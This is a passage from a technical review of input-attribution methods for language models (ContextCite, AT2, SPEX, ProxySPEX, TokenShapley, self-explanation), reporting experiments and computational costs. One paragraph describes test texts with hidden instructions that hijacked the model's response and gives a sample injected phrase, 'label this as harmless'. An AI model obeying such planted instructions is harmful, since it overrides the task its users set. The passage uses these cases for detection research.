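Here s_i shows whether sentence i is present, and w_i is its score. The fit minimises the squared error plus λ · Σ|w_i|, a penalty that sets most scores to exactly zero. The penalty lets ContextCite use fewer masks than sentences. In one example it used 32 masks for a text of 98 sentences. If a response depended a little on every sentence, 32 masks would not be enough.

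The effects of different parts are easier to add up in log-odds than in probabilities. In the example review, the first of "superb" and "laughed" raised the probability by 0.50 and the second by 0.10. In log-odds, the increases are 2.23 and 0.81, which are closer in proportion.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news summarisation dataset, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing new random sets of sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. Using more masks, up to 256, could improve it further.

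ContextCite was also tested on texts containing hidden instructions that hijacked the model's response, so the right answer was known. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a post that contains the words "label this as harmless".

### AT2: learning how to weight attention heads

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, is a trained method with the same aim. An LLM contains many attention heads, each of which computes how strongly to draw on every earlier token. Averaging these weights over all heads gave good explanations for Llama-3-8B in the ContextCite experiments but poor ones for Phi-3-mini. AT2 instead learns one coefficient θ_h for each head h:

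score of part i = Σ θ_h · (attention from head h to part i), summed over all heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns only 1,024 coefficients, one per head. Training runs the model 64,000 times, on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. It adjusts the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining parts correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original response.

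To explain a new response, AT2 reuses the attention weights that the model computed while generating it. If the software did not store them, recomputing them takes less than half the time of one forward pass. In tests on question answering, summaries and written reasoning, AT2 was about as faithful as ContextCite's procedure with many masks, and consistently more faithful than gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

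By the break-even formula, AT2 uses less total computation than ContextCite after about 64,000 / (32 − 0.5) ≈ 2,030 explanations if ContextCite uses 32 masks, or after about 250 if it uses 256. The explainer trained on Yelp reviews broke even after about 42,000 explanations.

AT2 also has an advantage over an L2E student, which receives only the text and the label. AT2 uses the same coefficients for every text, but applies them to the attention weights the model produced on the text being explained. If the model relied on a rare phrase such as "start to finish", the weights of some heads might show it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test this with planted evidence.

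Neither method has been shown to work on class labels, since the experiments mainly concerned generated answers. ContextCite should carry over easily, because the label can take the place of the response. AT2 is less certain to carry over. In one example, the answer to a question about a football match repeated several numbers from the text, and the head with the highest coefficient attended to words closely related to that answer. The label "positive" repeats nothing in the example review, so different heads may matter and the coefficients may have to be learned again from classification prompts.

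### SPEX and ProxySPEX: words that matter together

ContextCite and AT2 give each part of the text a single score. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, show what this can miss with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single scores credit "never" and "fails" separately, although they are positive only as a pair. SPEX therefore writes the output as a sum of terms for words and combinations of words. For "superb" and "laughed", the sum is

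probability = 0.70 + 0.15 · a + 0.15 · b − 0.10 · a · b

where a is 1 if "superb" is present and −1 if it is missing, and b does the same for "laughed". This gives the familiar 0.90 with both words, 0.80 with one and 0.30 with neither. The last term is negative because the words are partly redundant. Without it, the formula would explain 82% of the variation across the four cases. This share, R², is the measure of faithfulness that the SPEX experiments use.

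A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible terms, one for each combination of words. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It uses an error-correcting code to choose its masks, so that it can identify the combinations that matter from the changes in the output. It still needs to run the model about 20,000 times for a text of this length.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. It builds on the observation that when a combination of words matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, learn such patterns well. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the LLM's outputs on random masks and then extracts the terms from them. Its explanations were roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than those of a sparse linear model.

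The experiments used α · n · log₂ n masks for n parts, with α from 2 to 8. This is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 words and 9,000 to 36,000 for 500 words. Shapley sampling with 25 orders takes a number of runs within the 500-word range, so ProxySPEX needs few runs only by comparison with SPEX. Scoring 20 sentences instead of individual words would take about 170 to 690 runs.

Both methods were tested on film-review classification, but with DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned model, rather than a prompted LLM. The LLM experiments mostly concerned question answering. In one exception, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a true-or-false version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with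 "pulling" and "lever", jointly favoured the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was responding to the well-known version of the puzzle.

This example is easy to follow, but *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) warns that complex combinations of words are hard for researchers to interpret. Human rationales are also not well suited to judging such explanations, because they are usually plain sets of words.

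### Replacing the LLM with a cheaper model

Another way to save computation is to remove parts of the text and run a smaller model in place of the LLM. *AttriBoT* (2024) finds that smaller substitutes give explanations that are less faithful to the original model.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids altered copies. It stores every token of the source text with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored tokens with the most similar preceding words and counts each as a vote for which token should come next. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens. On two question-answering benchmarks, TokenShapley was 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier methods at finding the source of individual words.

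However, it does not suit class labels, because a token can score above zero only if it is identical to the token in the response, and the example review does not contain the word "positive".

| Method | LLM runs per explanation | LLM runs for training | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | 0 | Probability of the response |
| AT2 | less than 0.5 | 64,000 | Attention weights |
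| SPEX, 100 parts | about 20,000 | 0 | Probability or a similar score |
| ProxySPEX, 100 parts | about 1,300 to 5,300 | 0 | Probability or a similar score |
| TokenShapley | no altered copies | 0 | Numerical representations of the text |

### Training a model to predict its own answers

An LLM can also explain an answer in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how an answer would change if part of the input were missing. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without an added hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B". They compared the two answers to create the training target, a sentence stating that without the hint the answer would change to C, for example, or stay at B. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce this sentence from the question and the hint. The original model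 stayed fixed, so the copy is a post hoc trained explainer.

This is a classification task, with four letters as the classes. The table shows how often the explainer got the whole prediction right.

| Explainer | Explaining Qwen3-8B | Explaining Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| The explained model itself, untrained | 8.9% | 8.1% |

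Each model's own copy explained it best, which Li and colleagues attribute to models' privileged access to their own internals. In this task, a simpler possibility is that the copy predicts what the original would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. It shares the original's knowledge and mistakes, so it will often choose the same letter, even if it has no insight into how the hint affected the original.

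Training used 12,642 questions, each requiring at least two short runs of the original model. The paper also reports that self-explanation needs only 0.8% of the training data to match a simple baseline, but that result is for a different task, describing what features inside the network respond to.

Without training, only 8.6% of Qwen3-8B's explanations stated that the hint made a difference, although removing it changed the answer in two thirds of the test questions. Training clearly helped, but the explainer learned about only one kind of hint, always in the same place, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could pick out the decisive words in a film review. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with direct experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

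### Asking an untrained model to highlight its reasons

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the LLM which words led to its decision, which takes at most one more call. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested this with four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. They compared the words chosen by the models with those chosen by people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences, between 0.12 and 0.48 for signs of forced labour in news articles, and at most 0.24 for evidence about climate claims. The climate task was hard for people too, as the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.36.

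To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted words and measured how far the correct answer's lead in probability shrank. It shrank faster for the models' own highlights than for those from two gradient-based methods. But of these, they searched only the models' highlights for the words whose removal did the most damage, and masked those words first. When they masked the highlighted words in random order, the effect was weaker. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because they searched those in the same way, and the models' highlights were at least as faithful.

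The gradient-based methods also often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the marker that opens the text. An LLM needs these tokens to work properly, but they are not evidence for a label. The study collected highlights only when the model had classified the text correctly, so we can learn little from it about explanations of incorrect classifications.

Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama3-70B for the most important words in positive and negative reviews. They then blanked out those words, asked the same model to fill the gaps in a way that reversed the sentiment, and checked whether the model's label for the review changed. For long film reviews, replacing three words named by GPT-4o changed the label 44% of the time, and replacing five changed it 68% of the time.

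They also tried asking the model to write a minimally edited review with the opposite label before naming the words, which takes four calls instead of one. The rate rose from 62% to 69% for GPT-4o's top word in film-review sentences, but most gains were smaller, and with 100 reviews per dataset, many could be due to chance. A more basic weakness of the test is that the model can write strong new words into any gap, so without a comparison with randomly chosen words, a high rate does not show that the original words mattered.

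*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) also studies classification, but compares free-text explanations with the evidence that simple linear classifiers find in the same texts. It reports systematic differences between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, which could help flag errors. The comparison is weaker evidence about faithfulness, since the LLM may not rely on the same words as a linear classifier.

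A newer result is less favourable to self-explanation, though it concerns generated biographies rather than class labels. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares the text an LLM writes from only the selected parts of its input with the text it writes when those parts are removed. By one of the measures used, when the LLM had selected the parts itself, the text written without them was more similar to the original sentence than the text written from them alone. An external surrogate model made better selections.

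A user can measure the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of a highlight for a class label by running the LLM three times. Two more runs, using an equal number of randomly chosen words as the highlight, would show whether the original highlight does better than chance.
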